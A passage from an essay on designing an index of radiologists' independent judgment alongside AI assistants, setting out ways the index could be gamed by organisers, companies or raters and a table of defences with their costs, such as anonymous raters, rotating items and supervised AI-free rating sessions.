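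The test can make an assistant look better or worse than it is, so researchers can't correct the result by subtracting a fixed amount. They would have to compare the result with real conversations, which again requires the company's records. Testing the users instead avoids part of this problem, because a radiologist who can't read a scan alone can't hide that by guessing what the test is for.

### Defences and what they cost

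| Risk | Defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers change the definition to move the score | Publish the old and new versions side by side for several years | More questions for the experts, and two scores for the public |
| Governments, employers or companies press the experts | Keep the raters anonymous | Outsiders can't check who they are |
| Organisers alter or drop ratings | Publish every rater's answers without names, with hashes made on arrival | Colleagues may recognise a rater in a small field |
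| Raters coordinate or change their standards | Mix hidden vignettes into the questionnaire | Outsiders can't examine the vignettes while they are in use |
| Hospitals or AI companies train for the test | Replace some of its items every year | It is harder to compare one year with the next |
| Experts copy an assistant's answers | Hold supervised rating sessions without AI | Supervisors' time, and some experts will refuse |
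| Companies select favourable data | Let independent researchers draw the sample and auditors check it | Risks to users' privacy, and a company or a law has to grant access |

Several of these defences conflict. Anonymity protects raters but invites Sanyal and Arora's complaint about hidden experts. Publishing the individual ratings partly addresses that complaint but makes raters easier to identify, especially the bridge raters who are most useful to the model. Norway may have only a dozen people who could rate its radiologists, and perhaps one of them has also worked in Chad. Anyone who saw that a single rater had covered both countries could guess who she was, so the organisers might have to withhold the second country from the public file.

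Rotating the items has a similar drawback. If a test has 60 scans and the organisers replace 40 each year, only the other 20 can be used to compare one year with the next. Suppose radiologists get 80% of those 20 right. If two leak and everyone then gets those two right, accuracy on the 20 rises to 82%, which would hide two years of a decline of one percentage point a year. The organisers could reduce the risk by drawing the 20 from a larger secret pool, but someone would have to build and guard it.

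Sessions without AI would take fairly little extra time. The index of radiologists in twenty countries needs about 300 hours of experts' time a year, and one supervisor for every five experts would add 60 hours. But experts would need to look things up, and ordinary search engines now often show an AI-written answer first, so the organisers would have to supply the documents themselves. Their choice of documents could influence the ratings.

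Audits and data access would probably cost the most, and whoever paid for them would have some influence over the result. If AI companies paid, they should have no say in choosing the auditor, and the contract should let the auditor publish without their approval. The World Bank sold advice to the countries it ranked, so the organisers should also refuse to sell training or consulting to the hospitals and companies they rate, even though that income could keep the index going.

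No technical safeguard can stop people from choosing a definition of independent judgment that suits their own interests. But the company and the campaign group could agree in writing in 2026, before either knows the results, which skills count and how large a fall they would both call a decline. If they can't agree, the organisers can publish both definitions before the first ratings arrive and report both scores every year.
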